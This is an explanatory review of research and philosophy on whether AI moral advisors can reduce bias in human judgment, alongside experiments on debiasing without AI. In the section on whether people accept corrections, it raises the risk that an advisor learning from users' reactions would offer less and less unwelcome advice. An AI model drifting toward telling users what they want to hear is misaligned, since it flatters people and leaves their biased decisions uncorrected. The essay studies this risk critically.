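# Can AI assistants debias human moral and practical judgment?

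## What it means to debias a judgment, and how to tell whether it worked

Debiasing is any intervention meant to reduce the effect of a bias on what people judge or do. Psychologists have tried lessons, games, cash rewards, enforced pauses and decision aids, which are any outside support for a decision, from a checklist to a chatbot. The newest candidate is the AI assistant, a program that runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. Some philosophers and developers have proposed that an assistant that gives moral advice could correct the prejudices and errors its users fail to notice in themselves.

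Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice, Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, published by the news site 404 Media in November. That figure doesn't show whether the advice made their decisions fairer or sounder. Finding out requires first defining what makes a decision fairer or sounder.

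### Bias, prejudice and discrimination

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to let irrelevant information shape a judgment. For example, someone might sit through a dreadful film because the ticket was expensive, even though the money is gone whether they stay or leave. Prejudice is a negative attitude toward people because of the group they belong to, such as disliking new neighbours because of where they were born. Discrimination is treating people worse because of their group. A restaurant manager who seats one couple but turns away the next because of their skin colour is discriminating, whatever he feels about them.

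People can hold a biased attitude without acting on it. In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, the psychologists Axt and To (2024) describe a mock-jury experiment in which participants read unflattering information about the defendant in an assault case and were then told that it was inadmissible and that they should ignore it. They still thought the defendant more aggressive than did participants who had never seen the information, but they were no more likely to convict. Axt and To infer that a good way to reduce discrimination may be to keep people's feelings out of their decisions without trying to change those feelings. One mock trial is weak support for a general rule, but it does show that a change in attitude is poor evidence of a change in behavior, and vice versa.

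So a method that works on one of these problems may do nothing for another, as studies of warnings illustrate. In a study of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, students read a short text on "naive realism", the conviction that one sees the world as it is and that people who disagree must be misinformed. Afterwards, right-wing Jewish participants and Palestinian Israeli participants were more open to the other side's account. That study found a change in attitudes, but a warning in a mock admissions task didn't change decisions. Researchers told participants that looks, age, gender or race might sway them, and they favoured attractive applicants as much as before. Axt and To suspect that most people already want to be fair but don't know what to do differently. If so, a warning or a cash reward adds to motivation they already have plenty of. Their explanation covers only unintended discrimination.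 A sizeable minority of people want to act on their prejudices, and a technique that helps people live up to their own aims won't stop that minority from discriminating.

### How a moral judgment can be biased when people disagree about what is right

In his book *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from fifty-fifty odds, for example, and a biased referee departs from impartiality. This definition is hard to apply to moral questions because people often disagree about the norm itself, and each side tends to think the other is biased.

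Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, offer a way around this. They start with a transplant surgeon who told them about a call at three in the morning. A donor had died, a kidney was available, and he had minutes to choose which of his patients would get it. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of the patients more than others. People can see what is wrong with deciding like this without a theory of justice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that most people accept that a moral judgment should not rest on ignorance, confusion or favouritism, and show this by accusing their opponents of these same faults. Pointing out such an influence therefore holds people to a standard they already accept.

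In the surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe, the vast majority of participants said that race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs and wealth should have no influence on who gets a kidney. Nearly all said that urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success should matter. They split over criminal records and the number of children or elderly dependents. Two people can disagree about whether a criminal record should count against a patient and still agree that wealth should not matter. If one of them then keeps choosing the richer patient, both have reason to call those choices biased.

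Three tests follow from this, and each has a hole in it.

Many practical judgments contain a forecast, so one way to test debiasing is to check whether those forecasts become more accurate. This is easy with weather forecasts because forecasters find out whether it rained. It is much harder with hiring because, as Axt and To point out, nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job, so the record covers only the people the manager favoured. For many moral questions, no outcome would settle the matter. A hospital can record how long each transplant recipient lived, but that wouldn't show whether life expectancy should have outweighed years on the waiting list.

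One test is *consistency across cases that differ only in something irrelevant*. The tester changes a name, the wording or the order of the questions, and keeps everything else fixed. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, because if a judge approves one case and rejects the other, something other than the merits has made the difference. Expertise seems to offer little protection. Axt and To cite a study in which the order of moral cases affected professional philosophers as much as laypeople.

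However, a perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong. A reviewer of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* recalls a player's remark that the American football coach Vince Lombardi treated everybody the same, like dogs. The reviewer also imagines a basketball referee who misjudges one kind of collision every time, for both teams alike. A judge may also ignore a forbidden feature but rely on another that correlates with it, as post codes correlate with race and wealth. The test would miss this because two applicants from the same street would get the same answer, even though one group would still be disadvantaged. Finally, someone has to decide which differences are irrelevant, and the kidney surveys found no agreement on that for criminal records and dependents.

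One test is whether a person's judgments agree with a standard the person endorses. The tester asks people in advance which features should count, then works out from their choices which features do. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose having participants choose between two patients, or flip a coin, in cases where some features favour one patient and some favour the other. A machine-learning model then estimates which features drive each participant's decisions. A mismatch between the stated features and the estimated ones is a bias by the participant's own standard. The method cannot detect a bad standard. Someone who sincerely believes that churchgoers deserve kidneys first will pass the test by favouring churchgoers. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that a survey alone cannot establish which features really should matter.

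These tests can give different results for the same intervention, as an experiment with 6,292 participants shows. In *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022) had people admit or reject 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society. Each application included two grade averages, a rating for a letter of recommendation, an interview score and a photograph. By the researchers' formula, half the applicants were slightly better qualified than the rest, and attractive faces were equally common in both halves. The researchers could then separately measure how well participants told stronger applicants from weaker ones and how much lower a standard they set for attractive applicants.

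Participants who had to wait four seconds before answering became better at picking the stronger applicants, but they favoured attractive ones as much as before. Rehearsing a resolution to ignore the faces reduced favouritism in other participants without changing their accuracy. A short lesson on confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, reliably changed neither, although an earlier and more demanding training on the same bias had reduced reasoning errors in a business case. The favouritism went against the participants' own intentions. Afterwards, 94% of them in one round and 86% in the other said they had wanted to treat attractive and less attractive applicants equally, and most believed they had. An AI assistant tested only on accuracy could score well and still leave this kind of favouritism unchanged, and its users would probably not notice.

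### Four questions about any debiasing method

A decision aid that passes one of these tests once still needs further evaluation. The *aided effect* is the change in bias while a person uses the aid. *Retention* is how much of that change remains later, when the person decides without the aid. *Transfer* is whether the change extends to kinds of decision that the intervention did not cover. *New errors* are mistakes that the aid introduces.

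How much retention matters depends on the claim. Spectacles have a large aided effect and no retention, but they are still useful. If an assistant is always available when the decision comes up, its aided effect may be enough. But the claim that AI will make people better judges is about retention and transfer, which researchers have rarely measured, even for older methods. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) searched the literature and found 12 studies that had measured bias two weeks or more after an intervention. Only one of them had properly tested whether the improvement carried over to a different kind of problem in a realistic setting. They also warn against assuming that what works right after training will still work later.

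An invented example shows how the four questions divide up a result. A letting agent receives 200 pairs of rental applications. The two applications in each pair are identical except that the first has a common local name and the second a foreign-sounding one. Every applicant meets the landlord's requirements, so every refusal is a mistake. The agent works through one such set alone, a second with an AI assistant, and a third alone a month later.

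| Invented figures | Local name accepted | Foreign-sounding name accepted | Gap | All applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 172 of 200 (86%) | 148 of 200 (74%) | 12 points | 80% |
| With the assistant | 152 of 200 (76%) | 144 of 200 (72%) | 4 points | 74% |
| A month later, alone | 171 of 200 (85.5%) | 149 of 200 (74.5%) | 11 points | 80% |

The gap falls from 12 points to 4, an aided effect of 8 points. A month later it is back up to 11, so the agent has retained 1 point of the 8. The table has no data on transfer. To measure that, one would have to look at another decision, such as how quickly the agent answers repair requests from tenants with the two sorts of name.

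The new error is in the last column. With the assistant, the agent accepts 74% of these qualified applicants, down from 80%, so wrongful refusals rise from 80 to 104. In this version, the people the assistant was supposed to help are slightly worse off, with 144 acceptances instead of 148. The gap closed because the agent became much harder on everyone else. Researchers who published only the gap would count this as a success.

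Real studies must also show that the assistant caused the change. Following one agent over time can't establish that, because the agent might have changed for another reason, such as having a quiet month or guessing what the test was about. Researchers therefore *randomize* many agents, letting chance decide who gets the assistant, so that the groups should not differ systematically in anything else. The agents without it form the *control group*, and their results show what would have happened anyway. Control groups can improve a surprising amount. In one experiment that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, people who had watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later, apparently because they had taken the test before.

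*Preregistration* means that researchers put their hypotheses and planned analysis on record before they see the data, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards. *Attrition* is the loss of participants before the last measurement. It particularly threatens claims about retention, because the participants who disliked the assistant may be the ones who don't answer the follow-up.

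The *effect size d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. It lets readers compare studies that used different scales. In the second round of the honour-society experiment, participants who had to wait four seconds averaged 1.08 on the measure of how well they told strong applicants from weak ones, and the control group averaged 0.92. The standard deviation was about 0.48, so the difference of 0.16 gives the *d* of 0.33 that Axt and colleagues report. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average participant in the waiting group did better than about 63% of the control group.

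## The theoretical case for AI moral advisors and the objections to it

An AI moral advisor is an AI system that advises a person on what is right to do, whether or not it was built for that purpose. Philosophers were making a detailed case for such systems in the mid-2010s, years before most people had used a chatbot, so they had little to measure and mostly argued from what psychologists knew about human error. They argued, roughly, that people often fall short of moral standards they themselves accept because they are tired, rushed, badly informed or prejudiced. A machine could keep track of the facts and the person's standards without getting tired or disliking anyone, so on this argument a person who consulted it would more often decide as they think they should.

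### An advisor that works from the user's own values

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed a system that would monitor the user's body and surroundings for anything likely to distort a decision, point out the user's biases and recommend a course of action. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes details of the design before criticising it. The system might prompt a user facing a decision about fairness to hide the candidates' gender. It might warn a user who had slept badly that tired people tend to give too much weight to overall benefit, so the user's current judgment may not match their more lasting principles.

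To get a recommendation, the user first gives each value on a list, such as fairness, legality or family, a weight between 0 and 1. The system then rates each option against each value, from 1 (upholds it) to −1 (compromises it), and uses the weights to amplify or shrink those ratings. On the simplest reading, it multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results for each option.

A hypothetical landlord gives family a weight of 1 and fairness a weight of 0.2. Letting a flat to a cousin who applied last fully upholds family and fully compromises fairness, so it scores 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8. Letting it to the first qualified applicant rates −0.5 on family and 1 on fairness, for a score of −0.3, so the system recommends the cousin. If the landlord had given fairness a weight of 1, the scores would have been 0 and 0.5, and the system would have recommended the first applicant. The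 calculation can therefore help a landlord who cares about fairness but overlooks it, not one who cares little about it. The system would also adjust the weights to fit what the user does. That seems risky in a debiasing tool, because if a landlord kept giving in to favouritism, the system would lower his weight for fairness.

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) bases its proposal on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer." In Firth's theory, calling an act right or wrong means, roughly, saying how an ideal observer would react to it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can hold them all in mind at once. The observer is also disinterested (has no stake in the outcome), dispassionate (unmoved by emotion) and consistent, but otherwise an ordinary person. Critics objected that no human being fits this description. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that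 software might come closer.

Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would be dispassionate and consistent, always giving the same advice when the principles and facts are the same. It would also be disinterested, unless the user told it to favour someone. It differs from Firth's ideal observer mainly in taking its principles from the user. Firth's observer had to know *all* the non-moral facts, because selecting the morally relevant ones would have presupposed an account of morality. A working program has to select, so theirs would use the user's own principles to determine which facts are relevant. All its advice would therefore take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Users who couldn't state their principles could answer questions about cases and let the program infer them, or choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts had set up.

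Many of Giubilini and Savulescu's examples are modest, such as which bin a paper cup belongs in, but they are also concerned with prejudice and cite research on people whose racist intuitions distort their judgments despite their egalitarian principles. They don't want to discard intuition altogether, because it stands in for reasoning that would take too long and draws attention to things that may matter before a person has consciously thought about them. Disgust, for example, can alert people to antisocial conduct. Yet people who are easily disgusted are also more likely to condemn homosexuality, and their disgust need not reflect anything morally relevant about it. The advisor would do the long reasoning itself and point out the features that matter by the user's standards. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that software can't replace the emotions involved in approving of a judgment, and that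 people also need emotion to act on one.

This approach separates intuition from prejudice only when the user already rejects the prejudice. Someone who thinks disgust is good evidence of wrongdoing could enter that as a principle, and the advisor would apply it more reliably than he does.

### Predicting what a person would decide on a better day

Asking users for weights assumes they know them. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suspect that people are better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much each should count. Their method for allocating kidneys therefore infers the weights from people's choices. They also borrow from Firth, but more cautiously. They treat the disapproval of an informed, rational and impartial observer as evidence that something is wrong, but not necessarily as what makes it wrong.

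The researchers first ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators open questions about what should and should not influence who gets a kidney. The answers are vague and overlap, so the researchers merge duplicates, add features that ethicists have proposed and show the edited list to new participants.

Participants next choose between two patients whose features conflict. Just ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 kinds of patient and more than half a million pairs, too many for anyone to judge, so the researchers ask about the most informative ones. They then train a model on some of a participant's choices and test it on others. Unlike the landlord's simple sum, the model can let one feature change the weight of another. For instance, having five children may count strongly in a patient's favour, but count for little or nothing if the patient has a conviction for child abuse.

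A model that only copied a person's choices would copy the mistakes too, so the researchers plan to correct it. They follow Thurgood Marshall, the US Supreme Court justice, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. The researchers would estimate the effect of ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and seeing how their choices shift. They would look for confusion by varying the number of details. If someone gives a feature great weight when the patients differ in nine ways but not when they differ in three, overload may be the reason. To reduce bias, they would hide features such as race, then check whether Black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney, and adjust the model for any remaining gap. That check requires data on race, so the system as a whole can't be blind to it.

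These corrections depend on judgment calls. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that confusion can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to context. They had not tested all the corrections when they wrote.

In the last step, the surgeon woken at three in the morning picks a patient and then consults a model trained on the surgeon's own choices in hundreds of earlier conflicts. The surgeon has reason to be more confident if the model's prediction matches that choice, and reason to reconsider, or call the ethics committee if there is time, if it doesn't. Because the surgeon still decides, the effect of the aid depends on how the surgeon responds to a mismatch.

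### Advisors that ask questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think that advisors that work from a user's stored values leave the user with too little to do. Users don't have to understand how the advice follows from their values, and nothing encourages them to question those values. Lara and Deckers therefore think that if the machine stopped working, users might decide no better than before.

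They propose an assistant that begins with no set of values and gives no verdict. The user offers a solution and the assistant questions it, perhaps by challenging a factual claim, pointing out that a word has several meanings or showing that an argument is invalid. It would also tell users when their view differs sharply from common opinion, and warn them when hunger or lack of sleep may be affecting their thinking. It might ask the landlord why a cousin who applied last should come first, and whether he would accept that reason from someone who had turned his own daughter away.

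Lara, in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), later developed this into SocrAI, a conversational bot capable of moral reasoning of its own. Such a program has to choose which of the user's claims to challenge, which is hard to do without a point of view. Volkman and Gabriels, in *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), similarly object that the real Socrates had opinions. They prefer several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, such as Stoicism or Confucianism, that argue with the user and with one another. They compare the result to a library of interactive books. They accept that this disagreement may make moral improvement harder, and think that is appropriate.

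Questioning is seriously limited as a way of reducing bias, though, because it works on the reasons people give, and a bias may not appear among them. In the honour-society experiment by Axt and colleagues, most participants who favoured attractive applicants believed they were treating everyone equally. They could have defended each decision by citing grades and interview scores, and a Socratic assistant would have found little to object to. The kidney method has a better chance of catching this sort of bias because it examines patterns in what people choose. Volkman and Gabriels propose to judge their mentors by how clearly, cogently, profoundly and sensitively users take part in moral discussion, but a user could improve in all these respects and still favour attractive applicants.

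### Prejudice in the user and in the machine

An advisor that follows the user's values may also follow the user's prejudices. Klincewicz imagines a man, John, who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it, because he is prejudiced against Chinese people. An alert might help if John were unaware of his prejudice, but if he endorses it, an alert that the victim is Chinese only confirms his reason for doing nothing. John may even give fairness the maximum weight, since he sincerely cares about it but thinks it doesn't apply to Chinese people, so no setting of the weights would reveal his prejudice.

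Giubilini and Savulescu partly answer this objection by proposing that a panel of moral experts build in limits, so that the advisor would never recommend killing or stealing, for example, whatever the user's principles. A limit that excludes prejudice is harder to write. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, point out that a rule against racial discrimination could clash with a user's wish to favor minority-owned businesses. Someone would have to decide which should prevail, and people disagree about that.

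Volkman and Gabriels think Klincewicz has a point but overstates it, because greater consistency and better information can still help people who are already trying to do right. But they think an advisor that merely applies its users' values improves those users only a little, while one that pushes better values leaves anyone who disagrees to either obey or ignore it. Klincewicz prefers a more forceful advisor that argues from ethical theories such as Kant's. He expects it to persuade people whom other humans couldn't, partly because people sometimes trust automated systems more than they should. That might work on John, but the same misplaced trust could also lead people to accept a machine's bad arguments.

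An AI advisor may itself be biased, because LLMs learn from text that people wrote, some of it prejudiced. Liu and colleagues argue that an advisor for police officers that learned from past policing would be unlikely to give ethical advice about how to treat Black citizens. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg grant that AI can reproduce bias against marginalised groups and make it worse. They answer that engineers can measure a bias in a program and correct for it, which is much harder to do in a person.

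This is a good answer for the kidney model, which uses a short list of named features and always answers the same kind of question. An LLM has no such list, and people ask it about everything from wills to workplace quarrels. Its developers can test for bias by changing the name in a question and comparing the answers, but finding no bias on tenancy applications doesn't guarantee there is none on custody disputes. Even so, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) write in *Rage against the authority machines* that LLMs aren't susceptible to the same biases as people, and they cite no test of this claim. Researchers have since run many such tests.

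### Whether people can take the correction

Even if the advice is sound, the user still has to decide whether to follow it, and Liu and colleagues argue that this decision is open to the same biases as the original one. People tend to accept information that suits their outlook and attack information that doesn't. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which people's willingness to act on an AI system's judgment depended on whether it matched their existing moral and political intuitions. An advisor that learned from its users' reactions could make this worse, because it would offer them less and less of the advice they dislike. Choosing an advisor raises the same problem. Liu and colleagues recall Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest, he already knows roughly what that priest will say. Someone choosing among a Stoic, a Confucian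 and an Aristotelian mentor would also know roughly what advice to expect from each.

Giubilini and Savulescu expect unwelcome advice to do some good. In their example, a user who wants to be a strict utilitarian, doing whatever benefits people most overall, might be told that he should give half his income to charity. He might settle on a third and revise his principles to fit. They see this as reflection, in which he uses his principles and intuitions to correct each other. But it could equally be an example of what Liu and colleagues describe, since he has kept the part of the advice he could accept.

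Liu and colleagues also object to asking people for their values, because values shift with context and experience, and people are never free of bias when they enter them. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini, Porsdam Mann, Voinea and colleagues concede that people's values keep changing and that people often don't recognise them. They propose iSAGE, an LLM that developers would train further on a person's own views and past decisions, so that it could infer the person's values and reflect them back. But some past decisions are biased, so the model would need a way to tell values from bad habits. The kidney researchers at least plan to address this problem by presenting the same case in different words or in a different order and correcting for differences in the answers.

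### What people may lose by relying on advice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that moral skill depends on repeated practice, so people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose it. Landes and colleagues compare them to drivers who follow a navigation app and learn their way around more slowly. Losing the ability to read a map may not matter much if a driver gains a more useful skill, but they think nothing could make up for losing the ability to judge right from wrong.

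Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg find hope in the same GPS comparison, because drivers who know they don't know the route often do well to trust the GPS over their instincts. They call fears about lost skill overblown and expect the reduction in moral mistakes to outweigh any harm, but they give no evidence. The comparison also leaves out how people discover errors. A driver whose GPS fails notices on ending up in the wrong street, whereas moral mistakes can go unnoticed for years. Volkman and Gabriels warn that if people's own judgment withers, they will have nothing left with which to correct the machine's. That argument assumes that people are practising moral reasoning now, however, and a groggy surgeon with a few minutes to choose isn't getting much practice.

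A related worry is that people may defer to the advisor, adopting a view because the advisor holds it and not because they have weighed the reasons. Deference is harmless on most subjects, such as who the last Byzantine emperor was. The philosopher Alison Hills, whose argument Landes and colleagues report, thinks morality is different. Someone who learns from an authority that it is wrong to steal from a friend, but doesn't understand why, can't justify the judgment to others and won't know what to do in a new case. Other philosophers add that people who defer leave moral thinking to the rest of the community, or that virtue requires acting for the right reasons. Lara and Deckers note that Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their own system might encourage deference instead of deeper reflection.

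Landes and colleagues would therefore build machines that prompt people to see things for themselves, as one might point to the window instead of saying that it is raining. This is why they favour the Socratic assistant, but they don't think phrasing advice as a question is enough, because a question like "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can work as an instruction. Users have to take the machine seriously enough to think about its questions, but not so seriously that they do whatever the questions seem to recommend. Experiments can measure how often people strike this balance.

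Lack of understanding matters more for some purposes than for others. If an advisor stops a landlord from turning down a good tenant because of her name, she gets the flat whether or not he understands why refusing her would have been wrong. A hospital or letting agency that only wants fairer decisions might settle for that. But if Hills is right, people who merely defer will show little transfer, because they won't recognise the same mistake in a different setting.

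### The facts on which the argument depends

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that philosophers can't establish by argument. For example, the advisor has to be less biased than the person using it. Giubilini and Savulescu describe an advisor that is disinterested and consistent by design, but an LLM may not have those qualities. They cited IBM's Watson, a system that advised doctors, as an example of the technology they had in mind. Liu and colleagues report that IBM shelved the project in 2020 and that Watson had made "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations for treating cancer. The advisor also has to be compared with its actual user, because one that is fairer than the average landlord may still make a careful landlord less fair.

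Whether an advisor helps also depends on which of its corrections the user accepts. Suppose a manager makes 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong because of bias. The advisor objects to 15 of the 20 wrong decisions and, mistakenly, to 8 of the 80 sound ones. If the manager always defers to it, he ends up with 13 wrong decisions, because the advisor missed 5 errors and introduced 8. But if he accepts only 3 of the 15 good corrections, because the others conflict with his prejudices, and 6 of the 8 bad ones, because they suit him, he ends up with 17 + 6 = 23 wrong decisions. That is more than the 20 he would have made alone, even though the advisor's judgment was better than his.

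Whether the correction has to last depends on the assistant's design. The kidney model doesn't require users to retain the correction, but Lara and Deckers promise to make users better moral agents, so their assistant fails to deliver this if users decide no better without it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, quoted in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, doubts that such lasting gains come easily. He thinks it is easier to use AI to act as if one had some special intelligence than to become truly more intelligent by using it.

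Finally, the benefits have to outweigh the harms, including sound decisions overturned by bad advice and any loss of skill. Some harms won't show up in a study of individual users. Liu and colleagues expect that only governments or large companies could afford to build a general moral advisor, and they worry that the owner could use it to make people's moral judgments conform. With so few owners, an honest mistake could also spread widely. A prejudiced landlord can turn people away only from his own flats, but if thousands of landlords consulted the same biased advisor, the same applicants could be refused wherever they applied.

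## Experiments on debiasing people without AI

Psychologists have spent more than fifty years trying to correct biased judgment, mostly without AI, and a new aid would have to improve on their results. Axt and To sort the methods by whether researchers change the person's ability or motivation, how the person thinks a case through, or how the decision is set up.

### Why warnings and rewards do little

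The simplest method is to tell people about the bias, and Axt and To describe several experiments in which this failed. In one, participants weighed evidence on a question they already had views about, and telling them to be "objective and unbiased" did not make them weigh it more fairly. In another, people who were overconfident in their answers to trivia questions remained so after researchers showed them an example of overconfidence and urged them to avoid it. Participants in a mock sentencing task learned that having a trustworthy-looking face is unrelated to how someone behaves, but they relied on faces as much as before.

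After being warned about a bias, people still have to notice when it is affecting a judgment, know in which direction and how strongly, and have a better method ready. A manager who knows only that good looks sway people can't tell whether to mark an applicant down, or by how much. Noticing the bias is also hard. People learning a rule from an example tend to pay attention to its surface details, so they may not think of the rule when the next case looks different (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015, *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*).

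Rewarding people for accuracy doesn't teach them how to avoid bias either. In a mock admissions task, participants favoured attractive applicants just as much when accurate decisions earned a donation to a charity of their choice. Aczel and colleagues report that rewards mainly improve performance on tasks people already know how to do, such as clerical work. On harder problems, a reward can make people try harder with the wrong strategy.

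People make better decisions when they expect to have to explain them. In one experiment that Axt and To describe, groups chose an employee for a home for adolescents convicted of crimes. They had 16 facts about each applicant, some important, such as experience in social work, and others less so, such as smoking. Groups that expected to write a letter explaining how they had decided used more of the facts, and used them more consistently. In other experiments, this kind of accountability reduced bias against Hispanic students in a hypothetical assault case and against gay applicants in a mock hiring task. Axt and To suspect that accountability changes how people make a decision, whereas money only makes them try harder at what they were already doing.

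Even requiring a short explanation may help. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, report that in an earlier online experiment of theirs, people who had to explain each answer in a sentence or more did better on questions with a tempting wrong answer. But Aczel and colleagues warn that people who have to justify a decision may put their effort into the justification and leave the decision unchanged. For example, a prejudiced landlord could get better at giving respectable reasons for the same decisions.

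### Training that lets people make the mistake first

Training works better when people make the mistake themselves and then find out about it. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a detective game that they had helped develop with funding from a US intelligence research agency. Players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions on limited evidence, where they can show confirmation bias or blame someone's character for behaviour that the situation caused. At the end of each of three levels, experts explain the biases and give real examples. Players then estimate how biased they were, see their actual results, and do practice problems with immediate feedback.

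In one kind of problem, a baker replaces the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour, and the cake still turns out well. The task is to test whether the honey was responsible. Many people would use honey again, but players learn to bake the cake with sugar and keep everything else the same. If it turns out just as well, the honey wasn't the reason.

The researchers randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play the game for an hour or watch a half-hour video that explained the same biases and how to counter them. A second experiment used a new game and video about three other biases, including anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first number one sees. In the first experiment, 243 people completed the laboratory session, and in the second, 238 did. About 80% of each group also took the later test online.

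| Drop in overall bias score | Right after training | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

These are large effects for an hour of training, and about three-quarters of the games' initial benefit remained two or three months later. The videos were better at teaching people what the biases were. On a test of recognising and distinguishing the first three biases, video watchers' scores rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 and players' scores from 36 to 59. But the players' own judgments improved more, so being able to name a bias is a poor guide to whether someone will avoid it.

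Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of each drop may come from having taken the test before. That doesn't explain the game's advantage over the video, because both groups took the same tests.

There was also some evidence of transfer. The first game taught players to handle three forms of confirmation bias. Eight weeks later, on three other forms that the game hadn't covered, players still did better than they had before training (*d* = 0.65). But they were answering test questions, and they knew they were in a study of their judgment.

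### A test that students did not know about

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, looked for the same benefit when participants weren't expecting a test. Graduate students at the French business school HEC Paris signed up for the first detective game as a free course in managerial decision-making. In a separate class, with different teachers, they worked on a business case about whether a motor-racing team should compete on a cold day or withdraw. Withdrawing meant a certain, considerable loss, but racing risked an expensive engine failure.

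The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and it suggests no clear pattern on its own. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without a failure. Only students who compare the two can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. Someone who already favours racing may find nothing alarming in the first graph and stop there.

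Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. This is a reduction of about 13 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. Students who had played also wrote down fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it.

The students chose their own training sessions, so the more careful ones may have trained earlier. Trained students scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, though the game itself might have caused that. The difference in how many students chose to race remained when the researchers adjusted for this score and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the case. In that small group, 50.0% of trained and 85.7% of untrained students chose to race.

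The possibility that the training simply made students more cautious is harder to rule out. Trained students were less confident in their decisions. The researchers found that confidence didn't account for the effect, but a person can be confident and still avoid risks. Withdrawing from the race was both the correct choice and the safe one. A second case, in which the evidence favoured racing, would have shown whether trained students were reading the evidence better or just avoiding risk.

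### How long training lasts and how far it carries

This was the only experiment that met Korteling and colleagues' standard for transfer to real conduct. Their search produced 86 records, or 52 papers without duplicates. They kept 12 papers, which contained 17 experiments. All but one of the papers tested games or videos, and most found that games still had an effect at the last measurement, usually after 8 to 12 weeks.

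Korteling and colleagues still judged the evidence insufficient to show that training helps people much in real life. Most of the studies came from a single US intelligence research programme and covered the same six biases. Nearly all measured success with questions like those in the training, so participants might have learned a trick for a certain kind of question without getting better at making decisions. Korteling and colleagues also suspected that failed experiments had gone unpublished, and they wanted studies that last at least a year.

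Korteling and colleagues suggest that even the business students may have learned only a trick, since the game taught them to look for evidence against a hypothesis and the racing case rewarded doing so. That is a fair objection, but a trick that people learn in a detective story and then use unprompted in a racing case is still worth having. Korteling and colleagues also dismiss the result, saying that only about 19% of the students showed transfer, but 19% is the relative reduction. The correct figure is even smaller, at 13 in 100.

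Longer studies have appeared since. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) followed 113 students who took a semester of critical thinking at an American university and 284 who took other philosophy courses. The critical-thinking teacher introduced each rule through a case so easy that students stated the rule themselves. For instance, someone who may choose one of three envelopes opens the first, finds five dollars and takes it without looking in the others. Nearly everyone sees that this is foolish, and so commits to the rule that one should compare an option with its alternatives. For the rest of the semester, the teacher mixed in harder cases and reminded students who broke a rule that they had agreed to it.

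The researchers tested the students by describing some facts and asking how much reason these gave to accept a conclusion, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). In one question, the facts were that an anti-crime law had passed and crime had fallen by 3% over the next two years, and the conclusion was that the law had worked. Another type of question tested whether students would treat money already spent as a reason to carry on. On this type, the critical-thinking group's average rating fell from 5.37 to 1.41 over the semester, while the other students' average stayed at about 5.5.

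Sixteen months later, 94 of the 397 students answered a new set of questions, and the trained students still did better on four of the five biases. Among these 94, the gap between the groups on opportunity costs (the envelope problem) shrank only slightly, from 3.1 points at the end of the course to 2.6. The gap on regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, shrank from 2.8 points to 1.1. These comparisons are rough because the questions had changed.

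Only 28 of the 94 students had taken the critical-thinking class, and students had chosen their own courses. The researchers tested each bias with just one question, in the same format as before. They also included two arguments that students should find reasonably convincing, to check that the class hadn't simply taught them to reject everything. It mostly hadn't, but the trained students were somewhat more sceptical of these arguments too, so the training may have introduced a new error.

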